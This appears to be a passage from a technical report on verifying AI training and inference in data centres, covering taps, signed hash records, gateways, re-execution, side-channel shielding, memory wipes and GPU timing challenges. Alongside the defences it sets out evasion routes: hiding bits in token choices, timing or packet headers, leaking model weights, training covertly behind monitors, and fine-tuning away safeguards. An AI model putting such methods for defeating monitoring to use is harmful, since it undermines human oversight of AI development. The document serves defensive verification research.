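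### Ten covert jobs among 10,000 servers

Even an accurate classifier will mostly raise false alarms if covert training is rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 servers are running covert training jobs, and a classifier is right 98.2% of the time on both training and other work. On average, it will flag 9.8 of those 10 servers and about 180 of the other 9,990, so only about one alarm in 19 will be real.

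Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.9% of the servers and catch nothing. The false-alarm rate matters most, and in the counter study it was higher than 1.8%. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier caught 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. At those rates, the same 10,000 servers would produce about 10 true alarms and 306 false ones.

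A second test would remove most of the false alarms if its errors were independent of the first test's. Applied to the 190 flagged servers with the same 98.2% accuracy, it would flag 9.6 of the covert jobs and only about 3 of the innocent servers, so about three in four of the remaining alarms would be real. If each alarm takes an inspector one day to investigate, the second test would cut the work from about 190 days to 13.

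Repeating a measurement on the same server may help much less. Suppose half of the 180 false alarms come from legitimate jobs that always look like training, such as processing large batches of prompts. A second reading would clear nearly all of the other half, leaving about 92 false alarms. A different kind of measurement is more likely to distinguish such jobs from training. A server that processes prompts in bulk may have the power pattern of training, but it sends no gradients to other servers, so counting the bytes on its network links could clear it.

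Continuous monitoring creates more chances for error. A day has 2,880 half-minute windows, so a monitor that wrongly flags 1.8% of them would flag each server doing permitted work about 52 times a day. Requiring several flagged windows in a row reduces this, but perhaps not enough. The current probe raised one alarm in 8.8 hours, and at that rate 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 alarms an hour. One alarm is too little evidence to estimate the rate reliably, so the verifier would need much longer recordings of permitted work before using such a system at scale.

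In their study of facility power, Kimpson and colleagues instead combine the evidence over time in a running score. For each five-minute window, they calculate how rarely a facility without a large training run would show such a strong cycle. A result that would occur only once in a hundred windows multiplies the score by 5, while an ordinary result reduces it. The alarm goes off when the score passes 1,000. If the windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. The method raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

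At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per server, the 9,990 servers not involved in a large training run would produce about 10 false alarms instead of 180. But a faulty power controller or a regular overnight job could affect thousands of windows in the same way, and the method would count each window as independent evidence. The verifier would have to measure how often this happens at each site, using periods when it knows no large training run is under way.

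## Making a record that another party can check

A verifier who has counted bytes, copied packets or measured power still has to convince other people that the measurements are genuine. A second government or a court that did not watch the recorder might suspect the verifier of inventing data or the prover of editing them. Cryptography solves part of this problem. The device can publish a hash of the data when it records them, and anyone who later gets the data from the prover can hash them again and check that the hashes match.

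Most published designs deal with network traffic, so a tap between a group of GPUs and the outside world is a good example. An interposer or a power meter could supply data for the same kind of record.

### From traffic to a signed record

Before installation, the device generates a private key and a public key. It signs messages with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check a signature but can't produce one. The prover and verifier both note which public key belongs to the device on each cable. The private key must stay inside the device, since anyone who copied it could sign false records that pass every check.

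The device then divides the traffic into pieces and hashes each one. In an example from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, each hash covers 150 packets, each packet contains one token, and a model gives two answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the 120-token answer and 30 tokens of the other, and the next hash covers the remaining 40. The prover has to keep track of which data each hash covers to find that data later.

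Hashing data in larger pieces leaves fewer hashes to store but makes each check more work. If every packet had its own hash, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs at full capacity would produce about 200 PB of hashes a year. But if one hash covered a whole month, the verifier would have to re-run a month of computation to check it.

Very small pieces also let the verifier guess the contents. A model may have a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so if a hash covers one token in a predictable wrapper, the verifier can hash all 200,000 possibilities to find the match. A single chip as fast as a Bitcoin-mining chip could try 5.2 × 10²⁰ guesses in a month. If only about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point in a sentence, that is enough to recover nearly seven tokens in a row. The paper suggests putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing about 100 packets together.

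To protect the order of the records, the device can include the previous hash in each new one:

*H*ₙ = hash(*H*ₙ₋₁, *data*ₙ)

In a hash chain, each hash also covers the one before it, so anyone who deletes or changes an old record has to change every later hash too, and the verifier already has those. A Merkle tree instead hashes the records' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, is left. The device needs to sign only the root, and 20 hashes are enough to show that one record belongs to a set of a million. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* raises the idea of having taps sign such roots, so that the prover can't quietly drop hashes on their way to the verifier, but leaves it as an open question.

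In Cankaya's design, the prover and the verifier each record when a hash arrives, and the taps send no timestamps. If a tap added its own timestamp, the prover would have no way to check the last digits, and a dishonest tap could use them to send out the prover's secrets. For example, if the prover can confirm a nanosecond timestamp only to the nearest microsecond, the tap could set about ten bits of it without being caught.

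| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on a hash | The device with this key produced the hash | Whether the device was on the right cable |
| Arrival time | The hash existed by then | How long something held it back |
| Unbroken chain | Nobody removed or reordered records | Traffic that took another route |
| Original data that match the hash | The device received exactly these bytes | What the bytes mean and what produced them |
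| Re-execution with the same output | The declared model gives this output for this input | Whether other work ran alongside it |

If the device was on the right cable, a signature that matches the data shows that those bytes crossed the cable at about the recorded time. A program could have sent the same bytes from a disk, so the signature doesn't show that the servers trained a particular model.

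The developer doesn't have to help make this record, but re-execution requires the model and its software.

### A gateway that each side can check

The prover has reason to worry about the verifier's tap because it handles secret data and sends messages outside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (ICML 2026) proposes a Secure Gateway Device that lets each side check the other's processors. The device would sit where outside traffic enters the cluster, just after the prover's equipment removes the internet encryption.

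The verifier supplies the processor that hashes the traffic. An optical splitter on its output gives the prover a copy, and the prover detects any extra bits by recomputing the hashes from its own record of the traffic. The hashes then pass through a stage that the prover controls, which turns the light into bits and sends them out again on its own schedule. This removes any message hidden in the colour of the light or the timing of the pulses. The verifier uses another splitter to check that this stage forwarded the hashes unchanged. Both sides have to trust the splitters, but these are simple pieces of glass that an inspector can examine under a microscope.

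The gateway also limits what the prover can secretly send out in packet header fields that the sender may fill freely. For example, a data centre opening a connection picks a port number from about 28,000 possibilities, so each connection could carry nearly 15 hidden bits. A component called an active warden overwrites such fields. It can set padding to zero, but other fields must stay unpredictable, because an attacker who can guess a connection's starting sequence number may be able to hijack the connection. The warden fills those fields with random numbers, but whoever chooses the numbers could use them to send hidden messages.

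The two sides therefore generate the numbers jointly. Each side's device picks a number and publishes its hash. Once both hashes are out, the devices reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing a 1 where the two differ and a 0 elsewhere. Neither side can steer the result, because each commits to its number before seeing the other's. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk and the warden uses them in order, so both sides can confirm through their splitters that it used the right one. The warden must also store each replacement and translate the replies, which takes about 200 bytes of memory per connection.

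A prover could also hide information in the timing of packets. To prevent this, the warden holds them for, say, 10 milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule. On a 100 Gb/s link, each 10-millisecond window has room for 625,000 small packets, so the number of packets could still encode 19 bits, or about 1.9 kbit/s. The order of packets from different connections could carry far more. The paper proposes fixing both the number of packets per connection and the order of the connections, so that only the times when connections open and close could still carry hidden information. A prover could also send information more slowly by faking hardware failures that cut off answers at chosen points. At the normal failure rate for 200,000 GPUs, this would carry about 1,000 bits a day.

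The largest leak by far is in the model's answers. If the verifier's re-runs allow for small rounding differences, the prover can sometimes choose between two acceptable tokens, and these choices can carry about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens per second, the leak is 40 Mbit/s. At that rate, the prover could leak the 60 GB model from the earlier example in under three and a half hours, compared with 150 years at the rate Cankaya guessed for a strict gateway. This worst case assumes that the cluster runs at full load and that the prover controls every answer, but it shows that the gateway depends heavily on exact re-execution.

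The gateway doesn't limit hidden messages in incoming traffic. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* explains that it is hard to rewrite users' prompts in real time without changing their meaning. The prover could therefore still send hidden instructions for a covert workload.

So far the gateway exists only as a Python simulation that processed about 39 Mbit/s. The paper's cluster of 100,000 GPUs would send out about 320 Gbit/s, roughly 8,000 times as much. Researchers have built active wardens that handle 100 Gbit/s links, but assumed that everyone trusts the operator.

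A small team would need a few months to build a demonstration device. The main expense the paper estimates is storage. The prover would have to keep up to 1,260 PB of outgoing traffic a year, which would fill about 45,000 hard drives and cost about €22.5 million, under 1% of the data centre's price. This estimate is deliberately high because it assumes about 200 bytes of formatting per token. Compression and more compact packets could cut it by orders of magnitude.

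### Checking the data inside the prover's building

Once the verifier has the hashes, it needs to check the data behind some of them without taking the prover's secrets. Cankaya's system overview, a working draft for an agreement between rival states, places this check inside the prover's facility, so confidential data don't leave the building, even in encrypted form.

The taps in this design can't be reprogrammed and read only the outer structure of packets, which leaves an attacker little to exploit. Because the taps can't detect file boundaries, one hash may cover the end of one file and the beginning of another. The prover therefore writes a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which prompt, answer or file. The verifier doesn't have to trust the manifest, because a false entry should fail when the verifier checks it.

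A check has five steps:

1. The verifier sends in the hashes it has chosen, over a one-way link.
2. The prover supplies the original data, the manifest entries and the settings needed for a re-run.
3. Three small clusters, one each from the prover, the verifier and a third party, receive identical copies. Each recomputes the hashes and compares the data with the manifest.
4. Each cluster re-executes the declared work and tests whether it followed the agreed rules.
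5. The clusters compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves unless they agree. If everything is in order, the only output may be the list of hashes.

Re-execution needs fast GPUs, and a verifier may not trust any that it can buy. Cankaya solves this by withholding the declared output from the GPU. A small, simple device gives the GPU only the inputs, receives the result and compares it with the declared output. A tampered GPU can't copy the expected answer, so it has to do the computation.

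Many other proposals depend on a chip that both sides trust, such as Petrie and Aarne's auditable processor. Cankaya recommends that researchers give building such a chip very low priority when the two sides are rival states. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could plant a backdoor without adding circuits, by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon. Such a change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two hostile states would both accept, but by Cankaya's account they failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips.

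The alternative still requires each side to have chips it can trust, and Cankaya counts only chips that the party made and assembled at home, which few countries could do. The three clusters protect against tampering only if they don't share a flaw, which is hard to rule out when so much computing hardware comes from the same few suppliers. Checks at declared data centres don't help if a government can build another one without the verifier knowing. The verifier would first need a reliable way to track chips, a problem that both the gateway paper and the system overview leave to others.

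Cankaya's case against a shared chip is strongest when the chip is as complex as a GPU. The case is less clear for a small hashing device, because nobody has built the three-cluster system yet, and that system may be harder to secure than one simple chip.

### Whether a re-run gives the same bits

Re-execution settles a dispute cleanly only if an honest re-run gives exactly the same output, and GPUs have a reputation for not doing this. The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In a common 16-bit format, (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 gives 1, but 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) gives 0, because the format can't represent −65,503 and rounds it to −65,504. A GPU adds thousands of products in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests it processes together). *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a short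 calculation that comes to 0.002 on an NVIDIA A100 and 0 on an L40S.

These differences are predictable, however. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran language models repeatedly with ordinary software and got results identical to the last bit as long as the GPU model, the software versions, the number format, the batch size and the number of GPUs sharing each layer stayed the same. Swapping one GPU for another of the same model made no difference. Of these conditions, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the prover would need to log one extra whole number each time the language model runs.

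The exceptions were a few kernels that add parallel results in whatever order they arrive. Qwen 3 8B, a small language model, gave different results on every run with one such kernel, but identical results with another kernel for the same number format.

The verifier may not need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces GPU arithmetic on an ordinary CPU and predicts the exact results of four NVIDIA GPUs, including the A100 and H100. Most of the tests covered single blocks of a model with 4 billion parameters, but the program also reproduced a full pass through that model. Badash and colleagues independently reproduced large matrix multiplications exactly on a CPU in every test. Neither result shows that a CPU could re-run a frontier model quickly enough to be useful, and Cankaya hasn't yet optimised the program for speed.

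Other researchers think verifiers will have to accept small differences. *TAO* (2025) treats them as intrinsic to GPU systems that span several platforms, and accepts results within a calculated margin. *DiFR* (2025) points out that real services often mix GPU types and custom kernels. This is a serious problem for a customer who buys answers from an unknown set-up. It is less of a problem for a verifier with the legal power to demand software versions and batch sizes, but only if the developer supplies them, along with the model's parameters and any private kernels.

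Logging the batch size may also not be enough for some software. In Cankaya's tests, the number of other requests in a batch affected the result, but their content never did. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports a case where the content did matter. The software converted values to 8-bit numbers on a scale set from the whole batch, and a text's numerical representation changed by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs. With such software, the prover would have to store whole batches.

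The prover could instead choose arithmetic that is easier to reproduce. Baker and colleagues suggest whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order unless the total grows too large for the format. Some developers have written kernels whose results don't depend on the batch size. According to Cankaya, one early set reduced the system's speed by about 20%, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own. *EigenAI* (2026) describes an inference service that fixes exact driver versions and forbids kernels that add results in the order they arrive, so a verifier can check a result by comparing bytes.

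Cankaya's experiments covered only inference. A training step also has to combine gradients from many servers, and the verifier would need to know the order in which they were combined.

### How many records to check

The verifier doesn't have to re-run everything. In the earlier example, 300 random checks had about a 95% chance of catching a prover with 1% false records. More generally, if a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

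1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes 3/*p* checks. Cankaya gives these figures:

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false | Share of false records that a clean result rules out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | Above 2.95% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | Above 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% | Above 0.30% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | Above 0.10% |

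A clean result means less at a large data centre, because the same share of false records can hide more work. Suppose 3,000 checks on a fleet of 200,000 GPUs find nothing wrong. Up to 0.1% of the records could still be false, and 0.1% of the fleet's work is equivalent to 200 GPUs running full time. The checks will almost certainly miss a prover that falsifies ten records in a billion. The verifier must also choose records unpredictably, or the prover will falsify only those it expects to go unchecked.

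Because a few hundred checks are enough, even very slow methods may be usable. With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover could show that a declared model produced an output without giving the verifier's hardware access to the data. In zkLLM, a published system, one proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds on one GPU, so three GPUs could produce 300 proofs in a day. Cankaya keeps these proofs as a backup plan for now. One difficulty is that the proofs work with whole numbers and don't reproduce a GPU's rounding.

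### Telling a fault from cheating

An honest prover will eventually fail a check. Cankaya distinguishes three cases. If the prover can't produce data that match a hash, it has failed the challenge outright. If the data match but the re-run gives a different output, either the declaration was false or something broke. If the three clusters disagree with each other, no verdict is released and the parties investigate.

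Repeating the re-run on another cluster will expose a fault in the evaluation hardware, but it can't distinguish a fault in the original computation from cheating. Baker and colleagues note that a manufacturing defect or a cosmic ray can change an output. The tap will hash and sign the wrong output like any other, and every later re-run will fail to match it.

The number of failed checks can help distinguish honest errors from false records. Suppose one honest record in 10,000 contains such an error and the verifier checks 300 records a day. About 3% of days, or 11 days a year, would then bring at least one mismatch. If the verifier makes an accusation only when two or more of the day's records fail, honest errors would trigger one about every six years. This rule lowers the chance of catching a prover with 1% false records from 95% to 80% on any one day, but the chance over two days is 96%.

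This assumes that errors are independent, but one defective GPU could easily produce several in a day. A covert adversary could also keep its false records about as rare as honest errors. The verifier can't reliably detect cheating below the ordinary fault rate, so it benefits from making the prover's hardware more dependable.

Faults also carry a risk for the prover. A dishonest evaluation device could fail on purpose to answer a yes-or-no question about secret data, so each fault may leak one bit to the verifier. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance how many faults to tolerate. He leaves the investigation procedure open because he considers it a partly political question.

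### Guarding the device and closing other routes

The signed record loses its value if the prover can tamper with the device or send data around it. Cankaya assumes that cameras, sensors or guards watch the monitoring equipment at all times and that inspectors examine random samples of it. Seals and secret keys help, but the design doesn't rely on them alone. A prover that gained access to the device would have to keep it signing plausible hashes, because the verifier would notice if the hashes stopped.

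*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) addresses hidden channels that bypass the device. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Cankaya works. It aims to limit these channels to a few thousand bits per second, which is far cheaper than blocking them completely. At 5,000 bits per second, copying a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters out of the data center would take over three years.

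There are many such routes. Software can make ordinary memory chips emit radio signals, and in one experiment these carried 100,000 bits per second through 15 cm of concrete. Ultrasound has carried 17 million bits per second through 6 cm of steel. Power cables and the water in cooling pipes can also carry signals.

A standard formula, the Shannon–Hartley theorem, gives the most that any of these channels can carry:

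*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

where *C* is the number of bits per second, *B* is the width of the frequency band, and *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. To hold a radio band 1 GHz wide to 1,000 bits per second, the noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. The verifier can achieve this by weakening the signal, adding noise or both.

The proposed defences surround each group of eight racks with a sheet-metal enclosure whose openings for air and cables have at least two right-angled bends. A jammer inside adds random radio noise. The verifier's receiver can subtract its copy of that noise and check for any remaining signal. The cooling water falls freely into a tank at one point, which breaks the path for sound and electric current. A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if someone drills up from below. The verifier can also set its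 own electronics in clear resin with reflective particles. Cutting into the resin would disturb the particles, so the verifier can later check for tampering by comparing their pattern with its records.

Power cables are the hardest part because filters have to let low frequencies through and each group has 64 cables. If each cable leaves a 10 kHz band open, together they could carry 640,000 bits per second even when the noise is as strong as the signal. MIRI therefore suggests adding noise to the cables too, which could cut the rate to tens of bits per second per cable.

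MIRI estimates that parts for the enclosure would cost about $35,000 to $150,000 per group of racks, or 0.1–0.5% of the price of the racks. The range is wide mainly because manufacturers now make suitable power filters largely by hand, and nobody knows what they would cost in volume. The estimate comes from a three-week survey, and nobody has yet built or attacked a prototype. The estimate also leaves out guards and inspections. Taking apart ten racks to look for hidden transmitters could destroy $40 million of hardware, enough to buy the most expensive version of the enclosure for more than 2,000 racks.

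## Bounding computation that never leaves the chip

A signed record covers only data that cross a monitored cable, and a GPU can compute for a long time on data it already holds. The verifier can calculate how much computation could go unrecorded this way. To reduce that amount, it needs a more intrusive method than a tap: running tests on the prover's machines, slowing the links between them, or placing a monitor in or beside the chip.

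### Why matrix multiplication needs so little traffic

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which matrix multiplication makes up over 90% of a language model's arithmetic. When a GPU multiplies two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns, it calculates *n*² results, each of which takes *n* multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of about 2*n*³ operations. The two inputs and the result contain only 3*n*² numbers, or 6*n*² bytes at two bytes each. Doubling *n* therefore multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data by only four.

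Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations per byte moved. For this multiplication it is

2*n*³ / 6*n*² = *n*/3

When an H100 multiplies two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices of 16-bit numbers, it does about 2,700 operations for each byte it moves to or from HBM. At peak speed, the arithmetic takes 1.1 milliseconds and moving the data takes only 0.12 milliseconds. The GPU avoids extra trips to HBM by copying blocks of the matrices into its on-chip memory and using each number many times. For 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, the inputs and the result take up 25 MB, so they all fit in the chip's 50 MB cache.

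An outside verifier needs a different ratio, the number of operations for each byte that enters or leaves the server. Training the 30-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes 1.8 × 10¹¹ operations per token, or 45 billion per byte of text. The parameters, gradients and Adam's optimizer state need about 16 bytes per parameter, or 480 GB in total, which fits in the 640 GB of HBM on a DGX H100. A month of training would use about 184 GB of text. The prover could copy that text to the server's own drives, unplug the network and train for the whole month.

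### How much work fits out of sight

The ceiling for eight H100s at the start of the report was calculated at peak speed. Large training runs often reach about 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second on each GPU. At this rate, eight GPUs do about 8.3 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days. A tap on the server's network cards may record none of the traffic these operations cause.

Rack-scale systems make the unseen region larger. On DGX H100s, a 72-GPU job has to send gradients between nine servers, over links that a tap can reach. In a 72-GPU rack, those gradients stay on NVLink. With 192 GB of HBM per GPU, the rack could also hold the training state of a model with up to 860 billion parameters, compared with 40 billion on eight H100s.

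| Region behind the tap | Operations in 30 days | Share of 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s at 4 × 10¹⁴ per second each | 8.3 × 10²¹ | 0.08% | 99 years |
| Rack of 72 GPUs at 10¹⁵ each | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9% | 4.4 years |
| Planned rack of 576 GPUs at 10¹⁵ each | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 15% | 201 days |
| Pod of 9,000 TPUs at 10¹⁵ each | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 233% | 13 days |

The rate of 10¹⁵ is the H100's peak, so a real job on H100s would run slower. But it is about 40% of the peak for a GPU in NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, an earlier 72-GPU rack. Newer chips are faster still, and 8-bit arithmetic can double the rate, so the verifier has to redo the table for each chip generation.

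Whether these amounts matter depends on the rule. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. One hidden server is irrelevant to that rule, and one hidden 72-GPU rack would have to run for more than four years to reach that threshold. But the European Commission's guidelines use 10²³ operations as one sign that a model counts as general-purpose, and the rack would pass that in 16 days. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives 3.14 × 10²³ operations for training GPT-3, which would take the rack about 50 days.

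Rules about how people modify or use a model are easier to break undetected. Fine-tuning the 30-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens, perhaps to remove its safeguards, would take the eight-GPU server under ten minutes. A power meter can rule out large jobs on a server that should be idle, but a job this short could easily go unnoticed on a busy one.

### Slowing the links between racks

Hidden work on a hundred racks can produce one large model only if the racks exchange results. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) therefore suggests verifying which accelerators and network parts are connected to each other during a training run. Clymer, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, instead suggests unplugging the fast cables between racks and using taps to check that each rack's traffic stays below about 100 kB/s. Clymer estimates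 from Google's token counts that a rack equivalent to about 100 H100s takes in around 20 kB/s of text.

That estimate is an average over Google's whole fleet, and the limit looks too tight for a busy rack. In the earlier inference example, each H100 output about 22 kB of tokens per second, so a hundred H100s would need more than 2 MB/s, not counting the formatting around each token.

At 100 kB/s, the 140 GB of gradients from the 70-billion-parameter example would take 16 days to send, but a prover can avoid most of this traffic. Clymer cites Google research in which groups of machines exchanged updates about 2,000 times less often with little loss of performance, and other work that compressed gradients about a hundredfold. Clymer also estimates that racks could train separately for about four days between exchanges. The link can carry 35 GB in that time, so the prover would need only fourfold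 compression to send the whole update. These methods may work less well for the largest models, but the link limit alone leaves the verifier little margin.

Reinforcement learning needs even less communication. The model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Most of the computation is inference. Clymer describes a prover that generates attempts on the monitored servers, which hold 95% of its computing power, and uses the other 5%, at a secret site, to calculate the updates. Only the most useful attempts have to leave the monitored servers. The prover could disguise them as errors if the verifier's re-runs tolerate a 1% mismatch, as prototypes did when Clymer wrote. Cankaya later showed that ordinary inference software can give bit-exact results, which would make such mismatches much harder to explain.

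The prover also has to send the updated model back in. Sending a 3 GB part of it takes about eight hours at 100 kB/s, so the verifier could try to erase that part before the transfer finishes.

### Filling the memory with known data

To show that a server holds nothing hidden, the prover can overwrite all of its memory with data that the verifier chose. samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes how the engineering company Amodo Design tested this:

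1. The operator restarts the server with a minimal operating system that uses very little memory.
2. The verifier sends a short random number. From it, the server calculates 32-byte blocks called labels until they fill the memory. Each label is a hash of its own position and some earlier labels, so nobody can calculate a late label without first calculating many others.
3. The verifier asks for labels at random positions and sets a deadline for each reply.
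4. The verifier compares the replies with its own calculation of the same labels.

After a successful test, the operator reloads the declared model.

The deadline must be too short for a cheating server to recalculate a label it didn't store. If *q* is the number of hashes the server can do before the deadline, and *γ* is the smallest number of hashes needed to recreate a missing label, the test is secure when *q* < *γ*. Amodo assumed a deadline of one millisecond. Its CPU could do 40.9 million hashes per second, so *q* was 40,900, and the team set *γ* to 65,536.

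Many labels are too easy to recalculate, so the server has to discard them. One large calculation for 130 GiB of memory would take around 61 hours, because the server would have to compute about 2,000 labels for each one it kept. Amodo instead divided the memory among many small calculations. It estimates from tests on an H200 server that this method would take 43 minutes for a GB200 compute tray (one shelf of a GB200 rack), excluding its disks.

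Disks are far slower. Amodo's 1 TB test drive had an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB/s but averaged 160 MiB/s and took about 95 minutes to fill. At that speed, the 15 TB on a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours to fill. Writing to several drives at once might help, as might keeping the data centre's drives outside the monitored racks.

Clymer wants a wipe every few minutes, which is impossible if each wipe takes 43 minutes. Wiping the servers every eight hours would still stop the prover from using a 3 GB part of a model, and would take up about 9% of the servers' working time. But a 100 MB part arrives in 17 minutes, and Clymer sees no strong reason why developers couldn't eventually split a model into 10 MB parts.

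The wipe also has to be almost complete, because a 1 GB model would take up about 0.005% of the HBM in a rack with 100 GPUs of 192 GB each. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, Amodo's program wiped over 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory, leaving up to 5%. Amodo expects to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped on a large server. Data could also remain in the memory of network switches and in spare capacity on flash drives that the operating system can't normally reach.

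Another server could also supply the answers. Cankaya estimates that fetching data from a neighbouring server takes one or two microseconds, compared with 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds from local memory. A one-millisecond deadline allows either, so the prover has to wipe all connected machines at once or disconnect them. A probe right beside each server could perhaps time the replies precisely enough to tell local memory from a neighbour's, but Cankaya knew of no demonstration of this.

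### Timing a computation

Unlike a wipe, which interrupts the server's work, a timed challenge can run alongside it. Monfared and colleagues tested four such challenges in February 2026, in a setting where the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor its host computer. Each requires the GPU to return an answer, which should arrive late if other work is using the same resources.

- In a hash puzzle, the GPU searches for an input whose hash falls below a target. The search uses its general-purpose cores and its memory.
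- In a matrix puzzle, the GPU searches in a similar way but does large matrix multiplications, which use the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI.
- In a delay puzzle, the GPU squares very large numbers over and over. Each step depends on the last, so extra cores can't finish one puzzle sooner.
- In a memory test, the GPU keeps a large block of random data in HBM and has to hash parts of it when a challenge arrives at a random time.

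On a T4, a small data-centre GPU, hash puzzles took longer when a 1.1-billion-parameter model was running, and longer still with a 7-billion-parameter model. The delay puzzle also slowed down, but its times varied much less. On an H100, larger models also slowed the matrix puzzle more.

The memory test gave the clearest result. Monfared and colleagues gave an H100 a 60 GB block to hold. When they moved the block to host memory, replies took over 350 milliseconds longer, because PCIe is about 50 times slower than HBM. A 72-billion-parameter model also made the reply visibly late, because it was too big to share HBM with the block and part of the block moved to host memory.

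The verifier can check a matrix product without repeating the multiplication. To test whether *AB* = *C*, it picks a random column of numbers *x* and compares *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*, allowing for rounding. A wrong product passes one check at most half the time, and five in a row at most once in 32. For the matrices in the test, with 32,768 rows and columns, five checks take about 1/2,200 of the arithmetic needed to compute the product.

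The verifier must time many hash puzzles, because the standard deviation of the solving times is as large as their mean. The average over *N* puzzles has a random error of about 1/√*N* of the mean, so the verifier needs about 1,600 puzzles for a 5% slowdown to be twice that error.

Monfared and colleagues show that the response times differ, but they set no threshold for an alarm and give no rates of false alarms or missed detections. Declared work delays responses just as covert work does, so the verifier would need to know how much delay to expect from the declared work. The tests also do not identify a particular GPU. Each GPU model rounds numbers in its own way, so the tests would reveal a substitute of a different model, but a GPU of the same model elsewhere could respond in place of the busy one.

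The memory test reserves 60 GB of an 80 GB H100, which the developer then can't use for permitted work. The 20 GB left free is enough to train a model with about a billion parameters. In ten-minute trials, the test had almost no effect on power use or on the speed of a language model that fitted in the remaining memory. The three kinds of puzzle ran continuously, which used more power and memory and slowed the model down.

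Clymer's proposal for "proof of work or memory" avoids some of this waste by counting the declared work itself. The verifier re-runs a sample of it, measures how much computation or memory it needs, and compares the total with what the servers can provide. If declared work accounts for over 95% of the servers' computation or memory capacity, Clymer thinks the remainder is too small to help the prover much.

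Inference may not use 95% of the chip's computing capacity. In the earlier inference example, an H100 does 6 × 10¹² operations during each 18-millisecond read of the model, about a third of what it could do in that time. HBM is fully busy, but the arithmetic circuits are idle about two-thirds of the time. A covert job with high arithmetic intensity could use them without needing much HBM bandwidth. The verifier could demand matrix puzzles to use up the idle capacity, but the operator would have to pay for the electricity.

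These memory and computation tests are all active challenges that need a program running on the server, and a wipe also needs control of the operating system. Replacing cables needs no program, but it requires people inside the data centre and permission to change the network.

### What could be ready within a year

Clymer assessed which of these methods governments could deploy securely with a year's notice.

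| Method | Ready in a year? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the fast cables between racks | Yes | The prover can train with less communication |
| Limit each rack to 100 kB/s | Yes | The same |
| Re-run a sample of outputs | Probably | Hidden data may fit into 1% of the traffic; the target is 0.01% |
| Wipe the memory | Maybe not | It has to cover over 99.99% of memory, every few minutes |
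| Proof of work or memory | Probably | Nobody had demonstrated a robust version |

Two of the methods were certain to be ready, and Clymer expected them to slow training very little by themselves. Meeting the target for any one of the other three would probably make training impractical, at least until developers found new algorithms. In a later edit, Clymer was more hopeful, calling re-runs and proof of memory "probably workable" and expecting prototypes of some methods within months. These are one person's judgements after about a week of study, so they are more useful as a guide to what to test next than as a forecast.

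### Monitors in or beside the chip

A monitor inside the GPU could record work that never reaches a cable. In Shavit's version, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly stops the chip at random moments, about once every ten days, and copies the part of the model stored in HBM. The copy goes to the prover's storage, and the verifier gets only a hash of it.

Inspectors later visit a random sample of chips and read the hashes. For each hash, the prover must supply the matching copy and a record of the training that produced it, including the data and settings. The inspectors then check, without seeing the prover's secrets, that repeating the training would produce the same parameters. Shavit thinks it would be very hard to invent a false training record that produces the same parameters, but treats how to test this reliably as an open research problem.

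The number of inspections depends on the size of the run that the verifier wants to catch. For a 90% chance of detection within 30 days of the end of a run, Shavit's formula comes to roughly

inspections per year ≈ 2.4 × *A*/*H*

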